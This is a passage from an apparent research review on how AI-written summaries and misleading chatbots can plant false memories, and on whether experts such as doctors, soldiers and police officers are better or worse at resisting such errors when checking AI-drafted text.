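The groups averaged only 36 people, so a modest effect could easily go undetected. A gap as large as the one Sim, Eiger and Kohno found would probably have shown up, so the two studies' results may also differ because of the material, the timing or the kind of false detail. Participants in the traffic-sign study had a day or two to forget a single sign.

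A conversation with a chatbot may mislead people more than a summary does, because the chatbot can repeat a false claim several times in different words. In experiments without AI, repetition made misinformation more persuasive. Chan and colleagues add that people may pay more attention to an exchange that responds to them. But a conversation may also expose people to more false statements. To isolate the effect of talking, researchers would have to present each false claim the same number of times in the conversation and the summary.

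### Confidence in false and true details

False memories do more damage when witnesses are confident in them. Chan and colleagues report that average confidence in false memories was about twice as high among people who used the generative chatbot as in the control group (1.02 versus 0.475 on a scale from 0 to 3). The scoring makes these averages hard to interpret. An answer counted as a false memory only if it was at least one point above the middle of the scale, so an average below 1 seems to include zeros for people who had no false memories. A group with more false memories would then have a higher average even if its members were no more confident in them than people in the control group.

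The photograph study gives clearer evidence because people rated their confidence separately, from 1 to 7. People who saw videos of edited photographs rated their confidence in their false answers at 5.4 on average, compared with 5.0 for those who saw edited photographs without video and 4.5 for the control group.

Neither study found that people became less sure of what they remembered correctly. In the robbery experiment, confidence in true details averaged 2.26 after the generative chatbot and 2.28 in the control group. Chan and colleagues think this is because the misleading questions targeted only particular details of the event.

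In the 180-person study, by contrast, people who had talked to the misleading chatbot were less confident in their correct memories than people in the honest conditions, according to PsyPost. This is closer to the case of the doctor who remembers the right drug and then doubts herself. Lower confidence could be a step towards memory distrust, though it is not the same thing. The results may differ because a free discussion makes people unsure about more of the material than five targeted questions do.

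Pataranutaporn said that "people don't usually question their own memory", in a column reproduced in MIT Media Lab's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it*. He meant that people who might be suspicious of a fake web page don't usually suspect a false memory once they have formed it. The drop in confidence suggests that some people do question their memories, including correct ones, after talking to a misleading chatbot.

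### Planted errors and the errors models make

Before testing people, Sim, Eiger and Kohno examined what AI systems wrote about the accident without interference. They asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a low-cost Google model, to summarise two versions of the clip that differed mainly in the sign. They told the models to write at least 300 words of neutral fact, with no speculation. Each model summarised each clip five times, producing 20 summaries in total.

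SmarterArticles reports that each of the 20 summaries contained 7 to 21 mistakes. Twelve added things that were not in the clip, such as extra pedestrians or vehicles, and one stated that the pedestrian had not entered the road. On average, the summaries left out about half of the central details. Nineteen did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian.

The errors that participants later read were different. The researchers removed the sentences about details that differed between the clips from AI-written summaries and inserted text from other AI outputs. Someone who had seen a stop sign then read about a yield sign in otherwise ordinary AI prose. The 44.8% therefore measures how people respond to one plausible wrong detail, not how they respond to a summary that leaves out the collision, which was the mistake the models made most consistently.

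Leaving out a collision might do less harm, because the omission suggests no alternative and anyone who saw the accident has a good chance of noticing it. But O'Donnell failed to reproduce the finding that people resist blatant errors, so this may not hold. An omission could also do harm by failing to remind the reader of what happened. A doctor who reads a note that leaves out a symptom may be less likely to think of that symptom later, and the traffic-sign experiment did not measure this kind of loss.

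Twenty summaries of two animated clips, all from one prompt, are also too few to establish a general error rate. *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025) covers 120 clips. Raters found at least one factual error in 45% of the AI summaries and judged that 35.8% left out at least one legally relevant event. These results are much better than those for the twenty summaries, though the clips and the standards were different.

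Two other studies are closer to police work. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) tested an AI-generated incident report with 432 people. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied people who wrote statements about a robbery video with GPT's help.

### Accurate summaries and AI labels

Correct AI summaries can help people remember facts. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments on historical events that most Americans know little about. In the first, 193 people read roughly 500 words on the Seattle general strike of 1919, either in a blog post adapted from a University of Washington history project or in a summary by GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4. In the second, about 1,900 people read about the strike and about the Third World Liberation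 Front, a student protest movement that began in 1968. The human-written texts in the second experiment came from Wikipedia.

In both experiments, readers of the AI summaries answered more factual questions correctly, by about half a standard deviation, which means the average reader of an AI summary did better than roughly two thirds of those who read the human text. In the second experiment, the researchers had the model write versions with a conservative or a liberal slant, and readers of these also outscored the Wikipedia group. The advantage appeared at every level of education and digital literacy. Karell and colleagues suspect that the AI texts were easier to read. These texts tended to have shorter sentences than Wikipedia's and scored better on two standard measures of readability.

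The AI summary had an advantage in the first experiment because the researchers gave the model the five test questions with their answers and told it to include the information. In the second, they chose questions that could be answered from any of the texts. This comparison was fairer, and the effect was the same size. In both experiments people answered immediately after reading, so we don't know how much they remembered the next day.

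These results don't conflict with the experiments on false memories. Karell and colleagues made sure that the summaries contained the facts they would test, and their readers had no earlier memory of the events for a summary to distort. Their experiments show that a clear and accurate text can help people learn about something new. The same clarity may well help people remember false statements, but the experiments did not test any.

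Research on less controlled use of AI is less favourable. Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* describes seven experiments with more than 10,000 people, who learned about topics such as gardening and health from either a chatbot or a web search. The chatbot users learned faster but gained shallower knowledge, and they offered fewer concrete facts when giving advice on the topic. The tasks may explain much of the difference from the results of Karell and colleagues, whose second experiment used multiple-choice questions. These rely largely on recognition, whereas giving advice requires recall. People who searched several websites may also have done more work with the material.

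Knowing that AI had written a text made little difference to how much readers learned from it or how easily it misled them. Karell and colleagues told half the participants in their second experiment who had written the texts, and people learned as much from the labelled AI summaries as from the unlabelled ones. Sim, Eiger and Kohno told some people that a language model had written the summary of the accident and others that a human had. Both groups were equally likely to accept the wrong sign, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026). Distrusting AI or being familiar with it did not help people either.

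The photograph study is weaker evidence on this point than its discussion suggests. All four groups saw a label describing the second set of pictures as enhanced, including the control group, whose pictures were unchanged. The study shows that false memories can form despite a label, but without an unlabelled group, the researchers could not tell whether the label had reduced the number of false memories.

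Labels plausibly do so little because they don't identify which details are wrong. Someone who learns that an AI system wrote the summary knows that it may contain errors, but can't tell that the sign is one of them without remembering the actual sign.

Sim has concluded more broadly from her results that human oversight may not be a good answer to AI errors. The experiment supports part of this. Institutions often rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes, and that person's memory may no longer be independent once they have read the AI text. But the participants read a summary and then took a memory test. They were not asked to find and correct mistakes in the summary, as a doctor is supposed to do with a draft note, and people looking for errors may read more carefully. The participants also had no responsibility for what had happened at the junction.

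### Who took part

The evidence on AI comes from few research groups. Chan, Pataranutaporn, Loftus and the computer scientist Pattie Maes all worked on the robbery, photograph and article experiments. A separate team, Sim, Eiger and Kohno, also found that people often report a false detail after an AI text has suggested it, but their result does not replicate the finding about generative chatbots. No independent replication of that finding has come to light so far, nor has any chatbot study that included a human interviewer for comparison or tested domain experts on events or facts from their own field.

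Pataranutaporn and colleagues examined whether some people were easier to mislead. Younger participants formed slightly more false memories of the photographs, while education, scepticism towards the media and familiarity with AI filters made no significant difference. From this they conclude that anyone could form such memories, whatever their background or expertise. But the study did not measure expertise, since a degree does not make someone an expert on what the photographs show. The effect might have been different if, say, glaciologists had judged the picture with the melting ice.

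In the robbery experiment, people who were more interested in crime investigation formed more false memories. Chan and colleagues suggest that they engaged more deeply with the suggestions and fitted them into what they already expected of a crime. If so, expert knowledge might have the same effect, because experts have more expectations that a false detail can fit.

The finding is too weak to support that argument alone. Interest in crime was one of 17 factors in the statistical model, and with that many, about one would appear significant by chance at the usual threshold. Its *p*-value was 0.012, which would not be significant after a standard correction for the number of tests. Two other results would still be significant after the correction. People with more experience of AI technology in general were more easily misled, while people with more experience of chatbots were less easily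 misled. The researchers had not predicted this combination.

Interest is also different from knowledge. A fan of detective series may be no better than other people at observing a robbery. The model included personal experience related to crime scenes, which might be a better indication of relevant knowledge. This experience was not significantly related to false memories, but the estimate was so imprecise that the experience could have made people considerably more or less vulnerable.

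## Do experts have more false memories in their own field?

In the robbery experiment, people interested in crime investigation formed more false memories, but they may not have known much about it. Research on experts supports two opposite predictions about the doctor.

Experts' knowledge may protect them from false memories in their own field, because they sort what they see into finer categories and so confuse similar things less often. Wing, Burles and colleagues (2022), in *The structure of prior knowledge enhances memory in experts by reducing interference*, tested 66 birdwatchers and 57 people with other outdoor hobbies, such as gardening and fishing. The birdwatchers counted as experts if they could identify more than 20 local species and knew more than the common backyard birds. When both groups arranged pictures of birds by similarity, the experts sorted them mainly by biological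 family and the others by colour. In a memory test, the comparison group was more likely to think they had studied a bird if it resembled the others in the set. Resemblance did not mislead the experts, even with foreign species they could not name.

The other prediction is that knowledge makes false details feel familiar. Greene (2016), in *The more you know about a topic the more likely you are*, imagines a polar bear enthusiast who hears that a bear once got caught in a trawler's net. The enthusiast has never heard the story, but it feels familiar because it calls up things they know about endangered bears and Arctic fishing, and they become convinced that they remember the news. Similarly, a doctor who has often seen the name solifenacin, which most patients wouldn't know, might mistake that familiarity for a memory of Monday's visit.

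With one exception, the experiments in this section did not involve AI. Most of their "experts" were students who knew a lot about a hobby, not soldiers, police officers or doctors. Unlike in the three-step experiment, participants usually first encountered the false detail on the test itself, not between the event and the test. The results are therefore more relevant to whether the doctor accepts a wrong drug when she first reads the draft than to how reading it affects her memory afterwards.

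### Baseball, business and football

Arkes and Freedman (1984), in *A demonstration of the costs and benefits of expertise in recognition memory*, gave students four short baseball stories. Later the students rated individual sentences from 1 (certain they had read it) to 7 (certain they had not). A 45-question baseball quiz separated the 16 experts, who averaged 37 correct answers, from the 16 nonexperts, who averaged about 3.

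The experts did better when a false sentence got a detail wrong, such as a player moving up to third base instead of second, but worse when it meant nearly the same as the true one. For example, the story said that the infielders expected a "sacrifice", and experts were worse than nonexperts at telling this sentence from one that said "bunt". They probably remembered the meaning but not the exact wording.

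Experts also tended to accept sentences they could have inferred. In one story, the fielding team attempted a double play, but a runner scored from third base. A reader who knows the rules can infer that the double play failed and the batter reached first base safely. The story never said this, but experts gave the sentence stating it an average rating of 2.6, compared with 3.8 from nonexperts.

Because of a design mistake, the false sentence in another story contradicted the experts' knowledge. A manager brought in a new pitcher to face a left-handed hitter, and the sentence called the pitcher a right-hander. Managers usually pick a left-hander in that situation, so the experts rejected the sentence more firmly than the nonexperts did (4.7 versus 3.4).

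Arkes and Freedman then repeated the experiment with stories about Ohio University and nearby towns. Sixteen students at the university served as experts and 16 students at the University of Oregon as nonexperts. The Ohio students again did better with ordinary wrong details and worse with inferences. For example, after reading that steamboats had travelled up and down "the river", they found it harder to reject a sentence that said "the Ohio River". The groups did not differ significantly on synonyms. In both experiments, the comparisons for synonyms and inferences rest on only one or two pairs of sentences, so a single unusual sentence could have strongly affected the results.

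Most of the experts' errors in these experiments were also harmless, because the details they added were true. The batter was safe, and the river was the Ohio. Inference is riskier in a medical record, because what is usual for a diagnosis may not be true of the patient. Arkes and Freedman describe an earlier experiment in which students training as speech and hearing therapists read a list of symptoms of Down's syndrome. Those who recognised the syndrome later falsely remembered symptoms that had not been on the list. If an AI note adds a typical symptom that the patient never mentioned, a doctor who has made the diagnosis may readily accept it.

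Two later studies tested recall instead of recognition. Baird's *Experts sometimes show more false recall than novices* (2003) compared business majors with other students. The business majors recalled more business-related words that they had not studied, according to Castel, McCabe and colleagues' *The Dark Side of Expertise* (2007). They also recalled more of the words they had studied, according to Pansky, Oren and colleagues' *Positive and negative effects of gender expertise on episodic memory* (2018).

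Castel and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 40 undergraduates and American football. The students saw 11 animal names that are also the names of professional teams, including dolphins, broncos and bears, for one second each. The researchers left out eagles, panthers and cardinals, which are also team names. After a ten-minute puzzle task, the students had four minutes to write down the words they remembered. They then took a 30-question football quiz, and the researchers classed the 20 students who scored at least 18 as having high knowledge. This is a modest standard for an expert, since half the group met it.

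The high-knowledge students recalled more of the 11 names but also wrote down more of the three missing ones. Knowledge group accounted for 36% of the variation in correct recall and 14% of the variation in false recall. The groups did not differ on a second list, of body parts. Both sometimes recalled "leg", "head" or "nose", which were not on the list, and such errors were slightly more common than with the animals. Everyone knows a lot about body parts, so this fits the idea that well-organised knowledge produces such errors.

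But these results don't show that football fans have worse memories for team names. A fan who noticed what the animals had in common could have gone through the league's teams and written down each one that seemed right. A fan who listed all 14 would score 11 correct answers and three false ones without remembering any particular word.

### Gender and interest as substitutes for expertise

Pansky and colleagues used a recognition test, which can separate memory from willingness to say yes. They relied on average differences in what men and women know instead of recruiting experts. In a preliminary study, 40 students at the University of Haifa listed as many members of various categories as they could. Women named about eight cosmetics brands and men about two, while men named ten tools and women six. The researchers chose three categories in which women had listed more and three in which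 men had.

Another 80 students then studied lists of 12 items from these categories and from some neutral ones. A day later, they judged whether they had studied each of 54 items. A third came from the lists, a third were well-known items from the same categories that the researchers had left off the lists, and a third were unrelated. In the categories that people of their gender usually know better, students recognised 81% of the studied items, compared with 68% in the other categories. They also wrongly said they had studied 70% of the related items left off the lists, compared with 51%. They rated their confidence that they had studied these items at 63 out of 100, compared with 50 in the other categories.

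The researchers did not test how much these 80 students knew, and they stress that their categories describe averages, not individual men and women. The result is therefore evidence about categories that a group tends to know better, and weaker evidence about specialists.

*Not strange but not true* (O'Connell and Greene, 2017) was designed to measure interest, but it received wider attention as evidence about experts. The 489 participants ranked seven topics, such as football, politics and pop music, by how interesting they found them. They then said whether they remembered eight news events, four from their favourite topic and four from their least favourite. One event in each set of four was fictional. A quarter of the participants reported remembering the fictional event from their favourite topic, and 10% reported remembering the one from their least favourite. Participants also remembered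 more of the real events from their favourite topic.

Deasy (2016) wrote in the university's press release, *Knowing too much*, that experts are twice as likely to have false memories about their subject. By Greene's own account, the researchers did not ask participants to identify themselves as experts. People with more knowledge of a topic did report more false memories, but the researchers measured knowledge by the number of real events a person remembered. Someone who readily says "yes, I remember that" will score higher on this measure and will also accept more fictional events, even if they know no more than anyone else.

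The study bears on a dispute about why experts make these errors. *Knowing too much* (Mehta, Hoegg and Chakravarti, 2011), a paper on consumers that shares its title with the press release, reported four studies in which people compared products. Experts tended to recall matching features that had not appeared in the descriptions. For example, if only one camera's description gave its battery life, an expert might remember reading the other's too. The researchers attributed these false memories partly to experts' detailed knowledge and partly to their feeling more accountable for their judgments.

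Greene argues that accountability is unlikely to explain her results, since her participants did not claim to be experts or choose which topics to answer questions about. This suggests that false memories can increase without a sense of accountability, but accountability could still increase them further in people who feel it. The doctor has good reason to feel accountable for a note she signs, but that feeling might also make her check it more carefully. Neither study tested whether it does.

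### Signal detection

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well people tell studied items from new ones from how readily they say "I saw this". The method needs two figures. The hit rate *H* is the share of studied items that a person correctly says they saw, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of new items that they wrongly say they saw. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the standard calculations, including these two:

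*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of .50 becomes 0, .69 becomes about 0.5, .84 becomes about 1, and .31 becomes about −0.5. Sensitivity, *d*′, is zero for someone who cannot tell studied items from new ones. The response criterion, *c*, is how much familiarity a person requires before saying yes. A negative *c* means the person says yes readily, which psychologists call a loose or liberal criterion.

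Suppose a nonexpert says yes to 69% of the studied items and 31% of the new ones, and an expert says yes to 84% and 50%.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (*d*′) | Criterion (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexpert | .69 | .31 | 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 | −½ (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 |
| Expert | .84 | .50 | 1 − 0 = 1 | −½ (1 + 0) = −0.5 |

The expert recognises more studied items (hits) and falsely remembers many more unstudied ones (false alarms), but is no better or worse at telling studied items from unstudied ones. Expertise would therefore seem to improve memory if we counted only hits, and to harm it if we counted only false alarms.

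The experiment on gender-linked knowledge gave a similar result. Applying the formulas to its average rates gives a sensitivity of about 0.35 in the better-known categories and 0.44 in the others, with criteria of about −0.70 and −0.25, respectively. Pansky and colleagues used related measures that assume less about how familiarity is distributed, and found no significant difference in sensitivity but a significantly looser criterion in the better-known categories.

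However, students were better at telling studied items from unrelated ones in the categories they knew more about, because they recognised more of the studied items there. They accepted unrelated items only 16% of the time, and knowing more about a category made no significant difference to this rate.

Johnson, Simpson and Brady (2025), in *The Not-So-Dark Side of Expertise*, used signal detection to re-examine the football result. They tested fans of American football and ice hockey on their memory for team logos from both sports. As in the earlier research, the fans falsely recognised more logos from their own sport. The researchers then examined how hits and false alarms rise together as people become more willing to call a logo "old". The fans' memory was equally strong for both sets of logos, but they called logos from their own sport "old" more often, whether or not they had studied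 them.

In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the logos with game photographs that the fans had not seen before. This time, the fans remembered the pictures from their own sport better. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the apparent disadvantage of expertise comes from earlier exposure. A fan has seen a famous logo hundreds of times and cannot easily tell whether it feels familiar because of the experiment. A new photograph doesn't cause this confusion, so the fan's knowledge can help.

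This is a good explanation for logos, and probably for the team names that Castel and colleagues used, although those students had to recall the names instead of recognising them. It cannot explain all the baseball results, because a looser criterion would have made experts more willing to accept both the true sentence and its synonym. Instead, they were less likely than nonexperts to accept the true sentence and more likely to accept the synonym, which means their sensitivity to exact wording was lower.

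A change in *c* does not mean that experts are careless or have decided to lower their standards, because the formula measures the criterion relative to how familiar the items feel. If every item in an expert's field feels half a unit more familiar than it would to someone else, and the expert still requires the same absolute familiarity before saying yes, *c* comes out at −0.5. A person who deliberately accepted weaker evidence would produce the same figure. Johnson and colleagues' explanation, that the fans were confused about where the feeling of familiarity came from, fits added familiarity better than lowered standards.

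Confidence does not settle which of these is happening. The students in the gender study were surer of false items in the categories they knew better, and Pansky and colleagues take this as a sign that the items really felt like memories. But research on emotional words suggests caution. According to *The Effects of Individualized Arousal on Recognition Memory of Words*, people report vivid memories of such words more often mainly because they are readier to say yes.

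### Common birds and missing effects

Both predictions can be true of the same people. Wing, Gilboa and Ryan (2024), in *Interactive influences of prior knowledge on episodic memory*, showed photographs of birds to expert birdwatchers and novices, then showed them drawings and asked whether they had studied the species. The experts could name 62% of the local birds and the novices 2%, so the gap in knowledge was far wider than in the football study.

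The experts were much better than the novices at telling studied birds from new ones, and better with local birds than with foreign ones. They were also more willing to say they had seen a local bird before. When a new bird belonged to a family they had studied, they still rejected local species more accurately than foreign ones, because their better memory outweighed this bias. But when it came from a family they had not studied, they falsely recognised local species slightly more often than foreign ones.

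The researchers then used sighting records to measure how common each local species was. When experts could name a bird, how common it was did not affect their accuracy. When they could not, they were more likely to say falsely that they had studied a common species than a rare one. Novices showed no such pattern. The risk was therefore greatest for birds that experts had probably encountered often but never learned to identify. For a doctor, the equivalent might be a drug she often sees on other doctors' prescriptions but rarely prescribes.

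Beginners may have a similar problem with facts. *Learning More Than You Can Know* reports that after an introductory finance class, students claimed more familiarity with invented finance terms than students in a comparison class did.

Expertise also helped less with details that don't matter for identifying a species. In another test, participants saw two photographs of the same species and chose the one they had studied. The experts still did better than the novices, but by a smaller margin. Wing and colleagues compare this to a car enthusiast who remembers a car's model year but not its colour. Similarly, a doctor might remember which condition she treated but be unsure which of two suitable drugs she chose.

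The advantage also depends on how the material is organised. In *Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying Memory Advantages in Bridge Experts*, experienced card players recognised structured hands better than laypeople did, but not unstructured ones. They still recalled unstructured hands better than laypeople.

Other researchers have looked for more false memories in experts and not found them. In *Effect of Expertise on Recall and Recognition*, Chaviano, Martin and Fulton gave 69 undergraduates sentences about either football teams or *Star Trek* characters, and identified experts with a knowledge test in each field. Experts did not falsely remember more items than novices in either field, and they had better recall only for *Star Trek*, where they remembered 20% of the words and novices 10%.

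Chaviano and colleagues suggest that experts have more false memories in their own field when the material leads them to draw inferences, as the baseball stories did. Their own sentences only gave experts an opportunity to add items from the same category. But Castel and colleagues' list of animal names also offered only that opportunity, and experts still had more false memories. Chaviano and colleagues' study may have been too small to detect the effect. It had about 35 people in each field, and if half of them counted as experts, it had only about a 60% chance of detecting an effect as large as Castel and colleagues'. The study is a student poster, so it does not outweigh the other findings, but it is a reason not to treat the effect as a general rule.

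### A looser criterion when checking AI text

Johnson and colleagues present their result as good news for experts, and it is good news about their memory. But a checker with a looser criterion still accepts more errors, whatever the reason for it. In the worked example, the expert accepts 50% of false details and the nonexpert 31%.

How much this matters depends on how common errors are and how much harm they do. Suppose a doctor checks 1,000 details in AI notes against her memory, and 20 of them are wrong, which is close to the error rate of the scribe that also used video. With the neutral criterion from the example, she would catch about 14 of the errors but question 304 correct details that she failed to recognise. With the looser criterion, she would catch only 10 errors and question 157 correct details.

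With the looser criterion, she makes 147 fewer unnecessary checks but misses about four more errors, or one for every 39 checks saved. That may be a reasonable trade if most errors are trivial, but catching a wrong drug could easily justify more than 39 glances at a prescription. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured doctors' sensitivity to errors in their own notes in this way, and a real checker would not give every detail the same attention.

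An AI system's output can also affect how people judge what they see. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, the one study in this section that involved an algorithm, asked volunteers whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some first received information about the identity of the faces. This did not clearly change their ability to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones, and the researchers describe the algorithm's influence as a bias in judgment. The volunteers were not experts and had both faces in front of them, so the study is not evidence about experts' memory. But a doctor reading a fluent draft might be influenced both by her own familiarity with the drug and by seeing it already named in the note.

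What might help her depends on whether the problem is her sensitivity or her criterion. She can demand stronger evidence before she approves a detail, but if her sensitivity stays the same, she will also question more details that are correct. If the problem is added familiarity, she would need a stricter standard for the drugs she knows best. These are often the drugs she did prescribe, so the stricter standard would also keep her from approving many correct details. Looking at the prescription avoids this problem because it gives her information that her sense of familiarity does not.

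## Are trained professionals harder to mislead about events they took part in?

Soldiers and police officers sometimes misremember events from their own work, with or without a false suggestion. It is unknown whether they are harder to mislead than other people. We have found no experiment, including in work from 2025 and 2026, that gave professionals and laypeople the same false information about an event. Castel and colleagues' study of football fans can't settle the question, because the fans had only read a list of words. They hadn't taken part in an event, as the doctor did when she talked to the patient and chose the drug.

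The studies below come closer to her situation. None of them involved AI, and most concern the armed forces or the police.

### Soldiers after a mock interrogation

Morgan, Southwick and colleagues (2013), in *Misinformation can influence memory for recently experienced, highly stressful events*, tested 861 US Navy and Marine personnel at a school that prepares them for capture by an enemy. The researchers did not measure the participants' knowledge or skill, so they count as trained only because they were serving and taking the course.

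After four days of classes and four days of evading capture outdoors, the students spent three days in a mock prison camp. About 12 hours in, an instructor interrogated each student alone for half an hour. The student had to keep eye contact, and the instructor could slap them, punch them in the abdomen or slam them into a wall. Afterwards the students were short of food and sleep, and they listened to a half-hour propaganda speech as a group. They took the memory test a few hours after their release, about 36 hours after the interrogation.

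A control group of 158 people answered neutral questions, such as whether the interrogator had worn glasses. The researchers gave false information to most of the others in one of three ways:

- For 372 people, the test questions themselves contained it. One told them to describe the telephone in the interrogation room, and another asked what an armed man had argued about when he interrupted the interrogation. There had been no telephone and no such man.
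- A researcher visited 85 people in their isolation cells about an hour after the interrogation and handed them a photograph of a stranger. While they looked at it, the researcher asked whether their interrogator had given them food or a blanket, but never said that this was the man. They later saw nine photographs that included the stranger but none of the real interrogators.
- Another 246 people watched a video of the propaganda speech before the test. In two of its three versions, the researchers had edited in automatic weapons or grenade launchers. One of these showed instructors the students knew, and the other showed instructors they didn't know.

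The table shows the share of people who reported each false detail. For the weapons at the speech, the comparison group is the 75 people who saw the unaltered video.

| False detail | Source | Not suggested | Suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogator wore glasses | Question | 2.5% | 20% |
| Telephone in the room | Question | 10% | 98% |
| Wrong uniform | Question | 22% | 85% |
| Interrogator had a weapon | Question | 3% | 27% |
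| Stranger was the interrogator | Photograph | 8% | 76% |
| Weapons at the speech | Video, known instructors | 5% | 51% |
| Weapons at the speech | Video, unknown instructors | 5% | 11% |

The figures for the questions are the hardest to interpret. The control group was asked whether there had been a telephone, while the misled group was told to describe one, so some people may have described it only because they were told to. The question about the uniform offered a choice between two false descriptions, which also invites a wrong answer. Still, most people rejected the suggestions of glasses and a weapon, perhaps because they had spent half an hour looking at the interrogator and had paid less attention to the room.

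The photograph and the videos are better evidence, because the false information came before a neutral test, as in the three-step experiment. In the control group, which saw no misleading photograph, 53% still picked someone from a line-up that did not include their interrogator. Their choices were spread across the nine pictures, whereas those who had been shown the stranger's photograph in their cell mostly chose him. These participants may have recognised his face and misjudged where they had seen it, or assumed that the researcher had shown them the interrogator.

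Morgan and colleagues think the video with familiar instructors was more persuasive because people trust those they know, especially authority figures. Viewers of the other video may instead have realized from the unfamiliar faces that it did not show the speech they had attended. An AI note gives the doctor no such clue, since it has the right patient's name and describes most of the visit correctly.

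The researchers had no time to ask whether people remembered the false details or only believed them, and they had no civilian group for comparison. They consider it unlikely that people trained to resist propaganda are more suggestible than civilians, but say this needs testing. Learning to resist an enemy's pressure may do little to help someone work out where they saw a face they remember.

### A missile attack that never happened

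False information can also affect what soldiers report about a real deployment. For *Susceptibility to long-term misinformation effect outside of the laboratory*, Lommen, Engelhard and van den Hout (2013) interviewed Dutch soldiers two months after they returned from four months in Afghanistan. At the end of the interview, the researchers described a made-up, harmless missile attack on the base on New Year's Eve, including the sound of the explosion and the sight of the gravel afterwards. They then asked whether the soldier had experienced it.

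Eight soldiers said they had experienced the attack, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. The other 213 said they had not. Seven months later, when given a list of events and asked which had happened to them on the deployment, 55 of the 213 (26%) ticked the attack.

The study had no group that never heard about the attack, and people change their answers over time. Reports of the other events on the list rose by an average of 10% between the two occasions without any suggestion, so the 26% probably overstates the effect of the interview. That figure also rests on one tick in a questionnaire, which can't show whether a soldier had a memory of the explosion.

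Previous deployment experience gave at most weak protection. Soldiers on their first deployment made up 43% of the original sample but 55% (30 of 55) of those who falsely reported the attack. This difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including scores on a reasoning test. Soldiers with lower scores were more likely to make false reports.

Soldiers who had experienced more stressful events on this deployment were more likely to report the attack. Those who reported it had experienced about 17 of the 24 events on the original list, compared with 13 for the rest. The link was strongest among soldiers who were tense and easily startled around the time of the interview. Lommen and colleagues suggest that similar experiences make a false event more plausible and easier to picture.

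### The gun in the waistband

Police officers can make a serious error about an event minutes after it ends, even when nobody has misled them. In *Memory and the Operational Witness*, Hope, Blocksidge and colleagues (2015) put 76 serving Canadian officers, with an average of 12 years' service, through a simulated hostage-taking in pairs. One officer in each pair had a training handgun loaded with blanks and had to respond as if on duty, while the other stood alongside and watched.

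The hostage-taker, played by an actor, let his hostage go, threw down his knife and left the room. The officers watched on a screen as he tucked a gun into his waistband. He came back in, goaded them to shoot him, then turned quickly and threw out his hands. The gun stayed in his waistband, but 33 of the 39 armed officers fired.

The officers then sat in silence for at least 45 minutes before writing down what they remembered. In these accounts, 18% reported that the man had pointed a gun at them. They had not yet seen the researchers' detailed questions or talked to each other, so the error did not come from planted misinformation.

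The researchers had designed the scene to make officers expect a gun, and that expectation may have shaped what some of them saw or later remembered. Others may have inferred from the shooting that the man must have had a gun in his hand. Hope and colleagues also consider whether some felt pressure to justify firing. That explanation fits poorly with the error rates, which were 22% among the unarmed observers and 15% among the officers who could fire. Those who made the error were also surprised to learn that the gun had never left the man's waistband.

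Apart from this error, the written accounts were very accurate, with at least 92% of details correct in both groups, though the armed officers gave fewer correct details about the confrontation. The two groups then answered 94 specific questions and got only 57% right on average. On questions about the man's weapon, the armed officers were right 55% of the time and the observers 71%. An officer who writes a reliable account may therefore still misjudge a particular detail that someone else raises. Judging such details is closer to what a doctor does when she checks a draft.

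### What police officers notice

Dutch law allows a court to convict on one police officer's statement alone, but not on one civilian's. *The Thin Blue Line-Up* (Vredeveldt and van Koppen, 2016) reviewed the research on whether officers are better witnesses. Some studies found that officers remembered more correct details than civilians, and others found no difference. Officers' advantage was mostly in details relevant to a crime, such as weapons and vehicles.

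In two of the studies, whether police or civilians remembered better depended on the detail tested. After watching a video of a stabbing, 39% of officers picked the right knife from a set of eight, compared with 19% of civilians. After watching a video of a drug deal in a hotel lobby, 85% of civilians picked out the painting that had hung there, compared with 55% of uniformed officers and 50% of surveillance detectives.

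The drug-deal experiment, *Observing offenders* (2017), gave all 140 participants a list of what mattered most to an investigation and let them take notes. The police officers' reports were still more complete than the civilians', and the detectives' were the most accurate. The officers therefore had advantages beyond knowing what to look for, probably including practice at watching people and taking notes.

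Expecting crime can also lead officers to make mistakes. In an early study that Vredeveldt and van Koppen describe, officers were more likely than civilians to detect a theft that had not taken place.

Police work does not seem to improve memory for faces in general. Reisberg and Pezdek (2024) reached this conclusion in *Police officers have no advantage over civilians when making identifications*, based on 12 earlier studies and their own reading of a newer experiment by Tupper, Geisendörfer and colleagues (2023). That experiment, reported in *Police trainees versus laypeople*, compared laypeople with advanced police trainees. Tupper and colleagues argue that experience and specialisation might still matter. The surveillance detectives were better than both uniformed officers and civilians at identifying the people in the drug deal, which supports this argument.

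None of these comparisons included misinformation. They suggest that a police officer would be better able than a civilian to reject a false statement about the knife and less able to reject one about the painting, but nobody has tested this.

### How doctors remember cases

Experienced doctors may remember a case in a form that works well for diagnosis but poorly for checking a text. Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993), in *On the origin of intermediate effects in clinical case recall*, gave 120 people a 270-word description of a patient with an infected heart valve. The participants were 24 internists with at least two years' experience, 72 medical students in their second, fourth or sixth year, and 24 first-year students of other health subjects, who served as laypeople. Everyone studied the case for three and a half minutes, 75 seconds or 30 seconds, then wrote down all they could remember and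 gave a diagnosis.

Intermediate students recalled more of the case than either the internists or the beginners, but this advantage disappeared when time was short. Schmidt and Boshuizen argue that students work through the symptoms one at a time, linking each to what they know about the body, and so remember many of them. With experience, doctors learn to group these details under a single concept. An internist who reads about a drug user with a high fever, shaking chills, sweating, exhaustion, breathlessness and a fast pulse may store this as "patient has a septic condition".

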